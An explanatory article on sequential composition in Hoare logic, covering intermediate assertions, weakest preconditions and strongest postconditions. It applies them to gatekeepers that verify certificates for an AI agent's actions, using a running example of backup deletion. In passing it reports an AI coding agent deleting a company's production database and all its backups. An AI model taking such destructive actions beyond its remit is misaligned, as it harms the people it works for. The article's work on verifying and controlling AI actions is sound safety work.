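# Sequential composition in Hoare logic: intermediate assertions and certificates for AI actions

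## Background: triples, certificates and a three-step example

Hoare logic, published by the British computer scientist Tony Hoare in 1969, is a formal system for proving that a computer program does what it should. Its basic unit is a statement that if one condition is true before a piece of a program runs, another is true afterwards. To prove something about a sequence of steps, one proves a statement of this form for each step and then joins the proofs. Joining two proofs requires an *intermediate assertion*, a condition that holds between the two steps, which the first step guarantees and which is enough for the second to work.

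The same need arises when an AI agent acts on a computer system and a checker approves its actions one at a time. Each approval depends on an assumption about the state in which the action begins, which earlier actions produced. Whether the approvals together ensure a safe sequence depends on what each one allows the checker to assume about the next action's starting state.

### States, assertions and triples

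A *state* is the values, at one moment, of everything that a system's model tracks. For a small program, those are the values of its variables, and Apt and Olderog (2019) define a state in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* as a function that gives each variable a value. An *action* is a step that changes the state, such as a program statement or an AI agent's tool call (a request to another program, for example to delete a file). An *assertion* is a statement that is true or false of a state. If x is 7 and y is 2, the assertion x > y is true and the assertion x = 3 is false. Assertions seldom specify the whole state. They usually describe general properties of the values and relations between them, as Hoare (1969) remarks in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*.

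A *triple*, written {P} S {Q}, puts a step S between two assertions. It means that if P holds and S runs and finishes, Q holds afterwards. P is the *precondition* and Q the *postcondition*. In the triple

{x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

the step replaces the value of x by x + 1. Hoare himself wrote P {Q} R, with the program in the braces. Later authors moved the braces to the assertions because, as Apt and Olderog explain, this lets them insert further assertions anywhere in the program text.

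A triple is conditional. If x is −4 at the start, the step above produces −3, and the triple is still true because its precondition did not hold. So anyone relying on the postcondition needs a reason to believe that the precondition held when the step began. The published precondition and postcondition of a function, tool or action are together called its *contract*. Hoare already had in mind that once someone has proved such a pair for a subroutine, the proof of every program that calls it can use the result as a lemma.

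Whether a triple is true also depends on the model of the machine. Hoare lists three things a computer might do when a sum is too large for it: stop without a result, return the largest number it can hold, or wrap round to 0. Suppose x already has the largest value. On a machine that wraps round, x + 1 is 0, so the triple above is false. On a machine that returns the largest number, the triple is true. On a machine that stops, the answer depends on how one treats steps that never finish, which is discussed below under partial and total correctness.

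### Stronger and weaker assertions

An assertion A is *stronger* than B if A implies B but B does not imply A; B is then *weaker* than A. For example, x ≥ 10 is stronger than x ≥ 5 because every number that is at least 10 is also at least 5, but 7 satisfies only x ≥ 5. A stronger assertion rules out more states and so carries more information. Some pairs of assertions cannot be compared. Neither "x ≥ 5" nor "x is even" implies the other, since 7 satisfies only the first and 2 satisfies only the second.

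For whoever has to use a step, a weak precondition is good news, since it is easy to meet, and so is a strong postcondition, since it leaves more to build on. Take the true triple

{x ≥ 5} x := x + 10 {x ≥ 15}.

By Hoare's rules of consequence, the triple remains true if we strengthen the precondition to x ≥ 8 and weaken the postcondition to x ≥ 12. Weakening the precondition or strengthening the postcondition can make it false. For example, the triple with precondition x ≥ 5 and postcondition x ≥ 18 is false, because 5 becomes 15.

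Weakening a postcondition never makes a true triple false, but it discards information. The step here leaves x ≥ 18 whenever it starts from x ≥ 8, but the weakened triple guarantees only x ≥ 12. Suppose the next step needs x ≥ 14. The two steps work in sequence, but someone who sees only the weakened triple cannot prove this, because x ≥ 12 does not imply x ≥ 14.

### Partial and total correctness

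The words "and finishes" in the definition of a triple matter. Under *partial correctness*, every run that starts in a state satisfying P and finishes must end in a state satisfying Q. Under *total correctness*, every run that starts in a state satisfying P must also finish. Hoare's 1969 system proves only partial correctness, and its main example shows how much that can leave open. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over the nonnegative integers:

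```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

For x = 17 and y = 5, the remainder r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2, and the quotient q ends at 3. Hoare proves, with no precondition, that if the program ends, then x = r + y·q and r < y. If y is 0, the loop subtracts 0 from r forever. The postcondition would require r < 0, which no nonnegative integer satisfies. The triple is still true, because the program never reaches an end at which the postcondition could fail.

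To get total correctness, Apt and Olderog add y > 0 to the precondition and use the fact that r gets smaller on every pass but never drops below 0, so the loop must end. On the machine that stops on overflow, the triple {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is partially correct but not totally correct.

Besides infinite loops, Hoare mentions that a program may fail to finish because of numbers out of range, lack of storage or an operating system's time limit. He thought it was probably better to prove the absence of infinite loops but otherwise prove only that the program's result is correct if it finishes, and rely on the machine to give a warning when it has to abandon the program. This is sensible as long as something acts on the warning. If an agent's tool call hangs or times out, a partial-correctness guarantee for that call gives no assurance about the resulting state, so the next step cannot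 assume the call's postcondition.

### Origins

On 24 June 1949, at the Cambridge conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer, Turing (1949), in *Checking a large routine*, compared checking a program to checking a long addition. In his example, five four-digit numbers add up to 26,104, and because of the carries a checker has to go through the whole sum at one sitting. If the column totals are also written down, the checker can verify each column separately and then do one small addition. Turing wanted programmers to help in the same way, by making assertions about the states the machine can reach, which a checker could verify "in any order and quite independently", and by naming a quantity that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. According to Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, Robert Floyd rediscovered the idea eighteen years later. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning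 Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to every connection in a flowchart and required that whenever control enters a command with the incoming proposition true, it leaves, "if at all", with the outgoing proposition true. Floyd credited the methods of proof to earlier ideas of Perlis and Gorn. Hoare, who described his own treatment as essentially Floyd's, applied it to program text instead of flowcharts and gave it axioms and inference rules, including one for joining two steps.

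### Certificates and gatekeepers

Recent proposals for AI safety use this style of guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, since testers may miss a serious failure. It proposes a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case, this guarantee is a proof that anyone can audit. No output of the AI takes effect until the verifier has approved it.

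The world model is needed because harm depends on outcomes in the world. Without one, a specification can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. In the paper's DNA synthesis example, the world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help to produce a pathogen, and the guarantee for a given sequence is that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. As in this example, a guarantee can allow some risk. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and near the top they place any that give a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, with a formal proof as the special case in which the bound is 0.

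A *certificate* is checkable evidence that an action meets a stated specification. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that humans can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. The AI that searches for the proof can therefore be large, opaque and untrusted. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), uses *gatekeeper* for a safeguard that verifies such certificates, which a frontier AI model may have produced. In what follows, a gatekeeper is a trusted checker that lets an AI's proposed action run only if the action passes verification.

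The programme has since dropped the selection for its machine-learning track (interview published by ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance, with cybersecurity as the area for demonstrating it. How far gatekeepers can work is disputed. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithmic guardrail can block every program with a given non-trivial dangerous behaviour without also blocking some that lack it.

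The three parts translate fairly directly into Hoare's terms. The world model fixes what the states are and what each action does to them. The safety specification supplies assertions that have to hold. A certificate for one action is then evidence for a triple, and like any triple it needs a precondition. (In their example of translating code from one programming language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues list preconditions on the program's inputs as part of the world model.)

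Their definition fits less closely in one respect, because it attaches the guarantee to an AI system, whereas a triple concerns a single step. But they also see a reason to verify in smaller pieces. If a system runs only for a limited period before it must be verified again, the verifier has less to prove each time. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the same framework to individual tool requests, and has a checker examine a proof before each requested operation runs.

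Verifying actions one at a time raises the question of what the verifier of action 2 may assume because action 1 has a certificate. A single proof about the whole system would settle this internally. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to this question when they discuss compositional reasoning, which splits one large proof obligation into obligations on separate parts, possibly parts that follow one another in time. They concede that many AI components have no formal specification, so there are no ready-made contracts to combine, and they point to work by Sanjit Seshia and others on inferring these contracts automatically.

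### The backup example

Suppose an AI agent has to move a company's database to a new format. It plans three actions: copy the database to make a fresh backup, delete an old backup, and then migrate the database in place, rewriting the live data instead of a duplicate. If the migration goes wrong, only a backup can restore the data. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, relays a founder's account from April 2026 of an AI coding agent that deleted the company's production database and all its backups in one call.

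The state holds two values, n and ok. The number n counts the restorable backups and starts at 1 because the old backup is good. The Boolean ok is true exactly when the new copy will be readable. A copy operation can finish and still leave a file that nobody can restore. The actions work as follows.

| Action | What it does in the model |
|---|---|
| copy | adds 1 to n if ok is true; otherwise leaves n alone |
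| delete | subtracts 1 from n |
| migrate | needs n ≥ 1 beforehand; leaves n alone |

None of the actions changes ok, and all of them finish, so the difference between partial and total correctness plays no part here.

The safety rule is that n ≥ 1 always, meaning before the copy, after the copy, after the deletion and after the migration. A rule about only the final state would be weaker, because it would allow a period with no usable backup before the end.

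The verifier has the table, the rule and the starting value of n, but not the value of ok. This information is consistent with two starting states, one with n = 1 and ok true, the other with n = 1 and ok false. The assertion n = 1 holds in both states, but the stronger assertion "n = 1 and ok" holds only in the first, so the verifier cannot justify it.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, n, ok and the table make up the world model, and n ≥ 1 is the safety specification. The agent submits its actions one at a time, each with a certificate. Suppose the verifier has accepted the certificate for copy, and copy has run. The agent now asks to delete the old backup. To judge that request, the verifier needs a precondition, which must be an assertion about n and ok that the certificate for copy justifies.

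## The rule for joining two proofs

To let delete run after copy, the verifier has to join a triple for copy to a triple for delete. Hoare's 1969 system has a rule for this. On its own, the rule severely limits which triples can be joined, so it is practical only when combined with his rules of consequence.

### Assignment, consequence and composition

The *assignment axiom* covers a step x := f, which gives x the value of the expression f. It works from the postcondition P. Replace every x in P by f and write P[f/x] for the result. Then

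{P[f/x]} x := f {P}

is a true triple. If the step is n := n − 1 and the postcondition is n ≥ 1, the precondition is n − 1 ≥ 1, in other words n ≥ 2. As Hoare explains it, anything that is to be true of x after the assignment must be true of f before it, because x is about to take f's value.

The assignment axiom substitutes f for x in the precondition, although many people expect the substitution to be in the postcondition. Gordon (2016), in *Background reading on Hoare Logic*, shows that if the rule kept P as the precondition and substituted f for x in the postcondition, it would "prove" that x := 1, starting from x = 0, ends with 1 = 0. The correct axiom also requires that f have no side effects. Gordon's counterexample is an expression that sets y to 1 and then has the value 2. Since x does not occur in y = 0, the axiom would give {y = 0} x := f {y = 0} for this f, although y ends up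 as 1.

The *rules of consequence*, used in the background section, have this general form: from {P} S {Q} one may infer {P′} S {Q} if P′ implies P, and {P} S {Q′} if Q implies Q′.

The *rule of composition* joins two steps. Write S₁; S₂ for the step that runs S₁ and then runs S₂ from the state in which S₁ finished. From

{P} S₁ {Q} and {Q} S₂ {R}

one may infer {P} S₁; S₂ {R}. The same Q appears twice, and Hoare means this literally: the proven result of the first part has to be "identical with the precondition" of the second. Take the triples

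{x ≥ 5} x := x + 10 {x ≥ 15} and {x ≥ 14} y := x − 14 {y ≥ 0}.

The rule of composition does not apply to them, because x ≥ 15 and x ≥ 14 are different assertions. But x ≥ 15 implies x ≥ 14, so a rule of consequence can weaken the first postcondition to x ≥ 14, and then the two triples join. One could equally strengthen the second precondition to x ≥ 15. Both routes use the same implication, so it is convenient to build it into the rule:

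from {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂}, if Q₁ implies P₂, infer {P₁} S₁; S₂ {Q₂}.

The implication is an ordinary statement of logic that contains neither S₁ nor S₂, and it has to hold in every state. *Verification Conditions for Source-level Imperative Programs* (Frade and Pinto, 2008) describes how most modern verification systems use this. One component works through the program and collects the implications, and a separate theorem prover, which does not depend on the programming language, tries to prove them. The prover will not always succeed, because no algorithm can decide every implication in an assertion language as rich as the one Frade and Pinto use.

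Frade and Pinto also point out that the intermediate assertion Q in the rule of composition does not appear in the conclusion {P} S₁; S₂ {R}. This is awkward because anyone proving that conclusion has to get Q from somewhere else. For straight-line code, they can usually calculate it, as the next section explains.

### Chaining n steps

Hoare builds longer sequences by nesting pairs. Applying the two-step rule again and again gives a rule for n steps, which Gordon calls the derived sequencing rule. Suppose that these triples are true:

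{P₁} S₁ {Q₁}, {P₂} S₂ {Q₂}, …, {Pₙ} Sₙ {Qₙ}

and that Q₁ implies P₂, Q₂ implies P₃, and so on up to Qₙ₋₁ implies Pₙ. Then {P₁} S₁; …; Sₙ {Qₙ} is true. There are n − 1 implications, one for each joint. Gordon's version has two more, one at each end, for fitting the result to a specification whose precondition is stronger than P₁ or whose postcondition is weaker than Qₙ.

The derivation is by induction on n. For n = 2 this is the rule above. If the first n − 1 steps already have a joint triple {P₁} S₁; …; Sₙ₋₁ {Qₙ₋₁}, we can treat them as a single step and join it to {Pₙ} Sₙ {Qₙ}, using the last implication, Qₙ₋₁ ⇒ Pₙ.

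The rule is sound, meaning that it never leads from true triples to a false one. This follows directly from the definition of a triple. When a run of the whole sequence finishes, it has passed through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where step Sᵢ starts in sᵢ₋₁ and finishes in sᵢ. If P₁ holds in s₀, then Q₁ holds in s₁ by the first triple. Since Q₁ implies P₂, P₂ also holds in s₁, so Q₂ holds in s₂ by the second triple. Repeating this argument for the remaining steps shows that Qₙ holds in sₙ, so the joint triple is true.

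This argument uses each implication in only one state per run, the state the run reaches, but the rule requires the implication to hold in all states. A chain can therefore fail for a sequence that works.

In an example from Gordon, three assignments swap the values of a and b using a third variable, t. A and B stand for the starting values.

{a = A and b = B} t := a {t = A and b = B}

{t = A and b = B} a := b {t = A and a = B}

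{t = A and a = B} b := t {b = A and a = B}

Each postcondition is identical to the next precondition, so both implications are trivial. The first postcondition omits a = A, although it is still true at that point, because the next step overwrites a and nothing later depends on its old value. An intermediate assertion only has to include the facts that the remaining steps use.

### The start of Hoare's division proof

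Hoare's program for dividing x by y begins with two assignments, r := x and q := 0, and then enters its loop. The proof about the two assignments takes five lines, given here with the braces in their modern place:

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true implies x = x + y·0 | arithmetic |
| 2 | {x = x + y·0} r := x {x = r + y·0} | assignment axiom |
| 3 | {x = r + y·0} q := 0 {x = r + y·q} | assignment axiom |
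| 4 | {true} r := x {x = r + y·0} | consequence, from lines 1 and 2 |
| 5 | {true} r := x; q := 0 {x = r + y·q} | composition, from lines 4 and 3 |

The proof is easier to follow from the end. The goal is x = r + y·q, which must hold when the loop starts. Line 3 replaces q by 0 in the goal, and line 2 then replaces r by x. The result, x = x + y·0, is true of all numbers, so line 4 can drop this precondition.

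The intermediate assertion is x = r + y·0. The proof works because the postcondition in line 4 and the precondition in line 3 are the same string of symbols. Most people would simplify the assertion to x = r, but with x = r in line 4, the triples would no longer match, and Hoare would need to use consequence again, with the implication from x = r to x = r + y·0. Both assertions are true of exactly the same states, so either can serve as the intermediate assertion once consequence is available.

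### The backup sequence

In the model, `delete` has the effect `n := n − 1`, so `{n ≥ 2} delete {n ≥ 1}` is true by the assignment axiom. Starting from n = 1, `copy` leaves n = 2 if `ok` is true and n = 1 otherwise, so `{n = 1} copy {n ≥ 1}` is also true. Joining the two proofs with `copy` first requires that n ≥ 1 implies n ≥ 2, which fails when n = 1.

Copy can finish with n = 1, but only with ok false, because a readable copy raises n to 2. Running delete from that state leaves n = 0, so the company has no usable backup and the precondition of migrate is false. The verifier does not have the value of ok, so it cannot exclude this run and should refuse the request to delete.

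Suppose the agent instead tries to restore the new copy on a spare machine before deleting anything, and abandons the plan if the restore fails. In the model, this step, called check, lets the run continue only if ok is true, and it changes neither n nor ok. Every run that gets past check has a readable copy, and therefore n = 2.

To prove this by joining triples, the verifier needs to know more about copy than n ≥ 1. After a successful check, "n ≥ 1 and ok" would still allow n = 1 with ok true. Copy never finishes in that state, but the recorded postcondition does not exclude it. The postcondition has to relate n to ok:

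| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| copy | n = 1 | n ≥ 1, and if ok then n = 2 |
| check | n ≥ 1, and if ok then n = 2 | n = 2 |
| delete | n ≥ 2 | n ≥ 1 |
| migrate | n ≥ 1 | n ≥ 1 |

The four steps have three joints between them. At two of these, the assertions on either side are identical. At the joint between check and delete, the postcondition n = 2 implies the precondition n ≥ 2, so the four proofs now combine into one.

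The rule for conditionals gives the triple for check. To prove {P} if B then S₁ else S₂ {Q}, one proves {P and B} S₁ {Q} and {P and not B} S₂ {Q}. Here B is ok, S₁ does nothing and S₂ abandons the plan. In the first branch, the precondition and ok imply n = 2. In the second, the run never reaches the end of check, so under partial correctness the triple holds for any postcondition.

This treatment of the second branch is convenient, but the triple then gives no information about the state in which an abandoned run stops. The safety rule applies to that state too, so the verifier has to look at check's precondition instead. That precondition includes n ≥ 1, and check changes nothing, so an abandoned run leaves the old backup in place. This is why copy's postcondition should include n ≥ 1 even though the proof for delete doesn't use it.

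Alternatively, the agent could submit delete and migrate as the first branch of a conditional and do nothing in the second. Then every run finishes, and both branches end with n = 1. But a reader can no longer tell from a postcondition about n alone whether the migration took place.

The safety rule also covers the states between the steps, but a triple does not describe the course of the computation, as Cousot (1990) notes in *Methods and Logics for Proving Programs*. For example, {n = 1 and ok} delete; copy {n = 1} is true, although n is 0 after the deletion. So besides checking the triple for the whole sequence, the verifier must check that every intermediate assertion implies n ≥ 1, as each one does in the repaired chain.

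### Why an implication fails

In the original backup plan, the implication fails because the sequence of actions is wrong. A single run establishes this by starting in a permitted state, with n = 1 and ok false, and ending without a backup. A different proof would not help, so the repair has to change the actions.

The same implication can fail when the recorded postcondition is weaker than what the step achieves. Suppose the proof had assumed from the start that ok was true. Copy would then leave n = 2, and deleting the old backup would be safe. But if the certificate for copy still recorded only n ≥ 1, the implication would still fail. The official guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives an example. A method called Abs correctly computes the absolute value of x, but its postcondition is only that the result is at least 0. When another method calls Abs(3) and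 asserts that the result is 3, the verifier rejects the assertion.

Dafny rejects the assertion by design. While checking one method, it ignores the bodies of all others and uses only their contracts, which keeps verification fast. A method that always returns 0 would satisfy the same contract but make the assertion false. Adding the postcondition that the result equals x whenever x ≥ 0 repairs the proof without changing the code that runs.

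A third possibility is that the next precondition is stronger than the step needs. Suppose the published contract for delete requires n ≥ 3. After a successful check n is only 2, so the chain fails, even though {n ≥ 2} delete {n ≥ 1} is true. If the verifier has a proof of that triple, it can use it instead of the published contract, but it should first find out why the contract requires n ≥ 3. If the company wants two backups left after any deletion, the postcondition should be n ≥ 2, and the sequence is wrong.

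These situations can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues (2015), in *Your Proof Fails?*, describe a C program that works on arrays which begin with 0 and in which no element is negative or exceeds the one before it by more than 1. The main function finds the last element that is no larger than its predecessor, adds 1 to it, and calls a helper that sets all later elements to 0. The helper's precondition is that the array still has the required form up to the changed element. They consider four mistakes, each of which makes the proof fail at the helper's precondition, at an overflow check just before it, or at both:

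- The programmer adds 2 instead of 1. The array 0, 0 becomes 0, 2, and the helper's precondition is false.
- The main function's contract does not require its input to have the right form.
- The contract for the search loop allows the loop to change the array. In fact it changes only a counter, but the prover has to assume the worst.
- A lemma is missing, namely that no element exceeds its index. Code and contracts are fine, but the prover cannot rule out an overflow.

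Petiot and colleagues class the first two as *non-compliance* between code and specification, the third as a contract that is too weak, and the fourth as incapacity of the prover. An implication can be true even if the prover fails to establish it. To decide between the explanations, their tool first searches for a test input on which some assertion fails when the program runs. If it finds none, it searches for an input that shows a contract to be too weak.

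Their non-compliance category covers errors in the specification as well as in the code, so it includes both overly demanding preconditions and bugs. In both cases, a run reaches the second step in a state that violates the written precondition. One way to tell them apart is to continue a simulated run from that state. With n = 2 and a contract that requires n ≥ 3, delete ends with n = 1, which the safety rule permits, but with the unchecked copy it ends with n = 0. A good outcome from one state does not prove the weaker precondition, but it indicates which triple to try to prove.

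Small omissions matter more as chains get longer. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the contracts from 300 verified Dafny programs and had language models write new ones. Each program was a chain of two to five functions, with each function's output passed as input to the next. They found that a slightly weak postcondition can fail to imply the next precondition, and that this can disrupt later proofs even when each contract looks reasonable alone. Fragile specifications of this and related kinds, including contracts that were too strong, accounted for 39.2% of the failures. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentage can't be used to judge current systems, but the mechanism is the same whoever writes the contracts.

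Newer tools try to diagnose the failure before attempting a repair. *SkillForge* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorts Dafny's error reports into specification gaps, missing loop invariants, code errors and type errors, and sends each kind to a different repair routine. With GPT-5.5 and at most five rounds, it produced verified programs for 91.6% of 178 tasks, compared with 77.5% for the best baseline that only gave the error message back to the model. The systems differ in other ways too, so the sorting may not account for the whole gap.

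The sorting is partly guesswork. If the verifier reports that a postcondition might not hold, Liu and colleagues' system treats this as a gap in the specification, although faulty code can produce the same report. The corresponding repair may add a precondition, such as x ≥ 0. That makes the triple for this step easier to prove but the implication from the previous step harder, so in a chain the repair may only move the problem to the join between the two steps.

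### What a failed chain leaves open

A failed chain does not prove that the sequence is unsafe. Cousot proves that {P} S₁; S₂ {R} is true exactly when *some* assertion I makes both {P} S₁ {I} and {I} S₂ {R} true. One direction is the rule of composition. For the other, suppose {P} S₁; S₂ {R} is true, and let I hold in exactly the states where S₁ can finish after starting in a state that satisfies P. Then {P} S₁ {I} is true by construction. Any run of S₂ from a state that satisfies I completes a run of the whole sequence, so if it finishes, it finishes in a state that satisfies R.

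So a failed implication rules out one pair of contracts, and another pair may still work. In the division program, for instance, {true} r := x {r ≤ x} is true. But r ≤ x does not imply x = r + y·0, and a verifier that had only this postcondition for the first assignment would reject a correct program. (An assertion in Cousot's theorem can pick out any set of states. A tool with a limited assertion language may have no formula for the set it needs.)

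Frade and Pinto note that a wrong assertion cannot make the verification unsound, because it only creates a proof obligation that nobody can prove. Refusing every action whose chain fails is therefore safe for a gatekeeper, but it will block some harmless actions until someone supplies a better contract. Showing that the sequence itself is unsafe requires an actual run that goes wrong, or a proof that one exists.

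### When a step does not finish

The joint triple guarantees only partial correctness. If S₁ runs forever, S₂ never starts, and the joint triple is true whatever its postcondition. Cousot's extreme case is a loop that does nothing and never ends. If this loop replaces copy and check, then {n = 1} loop {n = 2} is true, n = 2 implies n ≥ 2, and the rest of the chain still holds. The proof is valid, and the old backup is safe because nothing ever deletes it, but the database never reaches its new format.

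If every step is totally correct, the same chain proves total correctness for the sequence. S₁ finishes in a state that satisfies Q₁ and therefore P₂, so S₂ finishes too, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. Gordon confirms that the rules used here are sound for total correctness, and that the loop rule is the only one of his basic rules that is not. If even one step has only a partial guarantee, so does the whole chain. For total correctness, the implications must also establish any precondition a step needs in order to finish. For example, the division loop ends only if y > 0, so whatever runs before it must leave y > 0.

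An AI agent may also start an action before the previous one has finished. By definition, S₁; S₂ starts S₂ in the state in which S₁ finished. An agent that gives up on a hanging copy after ten minutes and then asks to delete the old backup is running a different sequence, so the joint triple does not apply. A gatekeeper can refuse to start an action until the previous one has reported completion, or it can treat the time-out as an outcome with its own postcondition. If an interrupted copy leaves n = 1, that postcondition does not imply n ≥ 2, which the deletion requires, so the gatekeeper blocks it.

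## Finding the intermediate assertion

The rule of composition requires an assertion between the two steps but does not supply one. If the steps contain no loops, a verifier can calculate a suitable assertion backwards from the goal or forwards from the starting condition. It can also use Craig interpolation to extract one from a proof that no run goes wrong. Any assertion these methods can produce lies between two extremes, and comparing the extremes shows whether an intermediate assertion exists. Even if one exists, the verifier's language may have no formula for it.

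### Working backwards from the goal

The *weakest precondition* wp(S, R) is the assertion that holds in exactly those states from which every run of S that finishes ends in a state satisfying R. So {P} S {R} is true exactly when P implies wp(S, R). The idea comes from Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975). His wp also requires S to finish, and he later called the version used here the weakest *liberal* precondition. The two agree for steps that always finish.

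Three rules cover programs without loops:

wp(x := f, R) = R[f/x]

wp(S₁; S₂, R) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, R))

wp(if B then S₁ else S₂, R) = (if B then wp(S₁, R)) and (if not B then wp(S₂, R))

The rule for assignment is Hoare's assignment axiom. The rule for sequences uses the weakest precondition of S₂, wp(S₂, R), as the postcondition for S₁, so wp(S₂, R) is an intermediate assertion.

Take the backup example with the original plan, copy and then delete, and the goal n ≥ 1. Delete subtracts 1 from n, so wp(delete, n ≥ 1) is n ≥ 2. Copy adds 1 to n if ok is true and otherwise does nothing, so wp(copy, n ≥ 2) is

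(if ok then n ≥ 1) and (if not ok then n ≥ 2).

With n = 1 at the start, this reduces to ok. The calculation has therefore found the one fact that the verifier lacks.

The weakest precondition of a loop is harder to find, because the number of passes may not be known in advance and expanding the loop by one pass gives an equation with the unknown precondition on both sides. Most tools require the programmer to supply an assertion that every pass preserves, which Frade and Pinto then use as the loop's precondition.

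### Working forwards from the start

The *strongest postcondition* sp(S, P) is the assertion that holds in exactly those states in which S can finish after starting in a state that satisfies P. So {P} S {R} is also true exactly when sp(S, P) implies R. The rules are:

sp(x := f, P) = for some v, P[v/x] and x = f[v/x]

sp(S₁; S₂, P) = sp(S₂, sp(S₁, P))

sp(if B then S₁ else S₂, P) = sp(S₁, P and B) or sp(S₂, P and not B)

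In the rule for assignment, v stands for the old value of x, which the assignment overwrites. For example, if x ≥ 5 holds before x := x + 10, then afterwards x = v + 10 for some v ≥ 5, which simplifies to x ≥ 15.

Frade and Pinto apply both methods to the same three assignments, with the precondition x = 5 and y = 10 and the goal x > 10 and y = 5. With the calculation carried through to both ends, the assertions are:

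| Point in the program | Backwards | Forwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | x + y > 10 and x = 5 | x = 5 and y = 10 |
| after aux := y | x + aux > 10 and x = 5 | x = 5 and y = 10 and aux = 10 |
| after y := x | x + aux > 10 and y = 5 | x = 5 and y = 5 and aux = 10 |
| after x := x + aux | x > 10 and y = 5 | x = 15 and y = 5 and aux = 10 |

In every row, the forward assertion implies the backward one. The forward column includes y = 10 after the first assignment, although the next assignment overwrites y. The backward column omits y = 10 because nothing later depends on that value.

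Backward calculation is usually better when the whole plan is available. It keeps only what the goal needs, and it gives the exact condition that the start must meet. But it requires the later steps, which a gatekeeper doesn't have if the agent submits one action at a time. Such a gatekeeper can carry the strongest postcondition forward and, for each new request, calculate the weakest precondition of that action alone. After copy, starting from n = 1, it holds

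(n = 2 and ok) or (n = 1 and not ok).

The request to delete has the weakest precondition n ≥ 2. The gatekeeper's assertion does not imply this, so it refuses.

### How the formulas grow

Both rules for conditionals make two copies of the assertion they start from. Suppose the goal is x ≥ 10 and the last step is "if b then x := x + 1 else x := x + 2". The weakest precondition contains x + 1 ≥ 10 for one branch and x + 2 ≥ 10 for the other. A similar conditional before this one turns the two copies into four. A program of 20 such conditionals, each one short line, produces 2²⁰ copies, more than a million.

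Assignments can have the same effect in the backward direction, because the rule replaces every x with f. If the program runs x := x + x twenty times, a goal that contains x once becomes a formula that contains it 2²⁰ times, unless the tool simplifies along the way. In the forward direction, each assignment instead adds a quantified variable for the old value of x, and solvers often handle quantifiers badly.

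Frade and Pinto describe the remedy that the developers of the ESC program checkers found. The tool first gives a variable a new name each time it changes, so that x := x + 1 becomes the assumption x₁ = x + 1. After this translation no step changes the state, and the weakest precondition of a program C takes the form

wp(C, Q) = wp(C, true) and (if not wp(C, false) then Q).

Here C may contain checks that can fail, and wp(C, true) holds when none of them fails. The assertion wp(C, false) holds when C cannot finish normally. So the formula requires that no check fails and that Q holds whenever C can finish normally. Q now occurs only once, however many branches C has. In the worst case the formula grows with the square of the program's length, but in practice growth is usually close to linear. The solver still has to handle all the branches, so a short formula can be hard to prove.

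### The range of admissible assertions

The two calculations meet at the joint between S₁ and S₂. The triple {P} S₁; S₂ {R} is true exactly when

sp(S₁, P) implies wp(S₂, R).

To prove this, let t be any state in which S₁ can finish after starting in a state that satisfies P. These are exactly the states that satisfy sp(S₁, P). The triple for the sequence is true if and only if, from every such t, every run of S₂ that finishes ends in a state satisfying R, which means that t satisfies wp(S₂, R). So the triple is true exactly when every state that satisfies sp(S₁, P) also satisfies wp(S₂, R).

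For any assertion I, the triple {P} S₁ {I} is true exactly when sp(S₁, P) implies I, and {I} S₂ {R} is true exactly when I implies wp(S₂, R). The possible intermediate assertions are therefore those between sp(S₁, P) and wp(S₂, R) in strength, inclusive. The previous section used the strongest postcondition, without naming it, to show that a true triple always has an intermediate assertion.

Starting from n = 1 and ok, copy has the strongest postcondition "n = 2 and ok", and delete has the weakest precondition n ≥ 2. Here are some candidates for the assertion between them:

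| Candidate | Does "n = 2 and ok" imply it? | Does it imply n ≥ 2? |
|---|---|---|
| n = 2 and ok | yes | yes |
| n = 2 | yes | yes |
| n ≥ 2 and ok | yes | yes |
| n is even and positive | yes | yes |
| n ≥ 2 | yes | yes |
| n ≥ 1 and ok | yes | no |
| n ≥ 3 | no | yes |

The first five work as intermediate assertions. Some of them are incomparable, because "n ≥ 2 and ok" permits n = 3 and "n is even and positive" permits ok to be false. If two assertions work, so do their conjunction and disjunction.

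The choice matters when somebody publishes the assertion as a contract. If the company later changes copy so that it writes two duplicates, n = 2 becomes false but n ≥ 2 remains true. But a later step that needs ok can use "n = 2 and ok" and not n ≥ 2. Only the strongest postcondition is safe for every possible next step. If the next step does nothing and its goal is the strongest postcondition itself, the program reaches that goal, but a weaker assertion is not enough to prove it.

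Sometimes only one intermediate assertion works, up to equivalence. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025) gives an example in which x starts out divisible by 3, the program adds 1 and then 2, and x must again be divisible by 3. The strongest postcondition of the first addition and the weakest precondition of the second are both that x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so any valid intermediate assertion is equivalent to this one.

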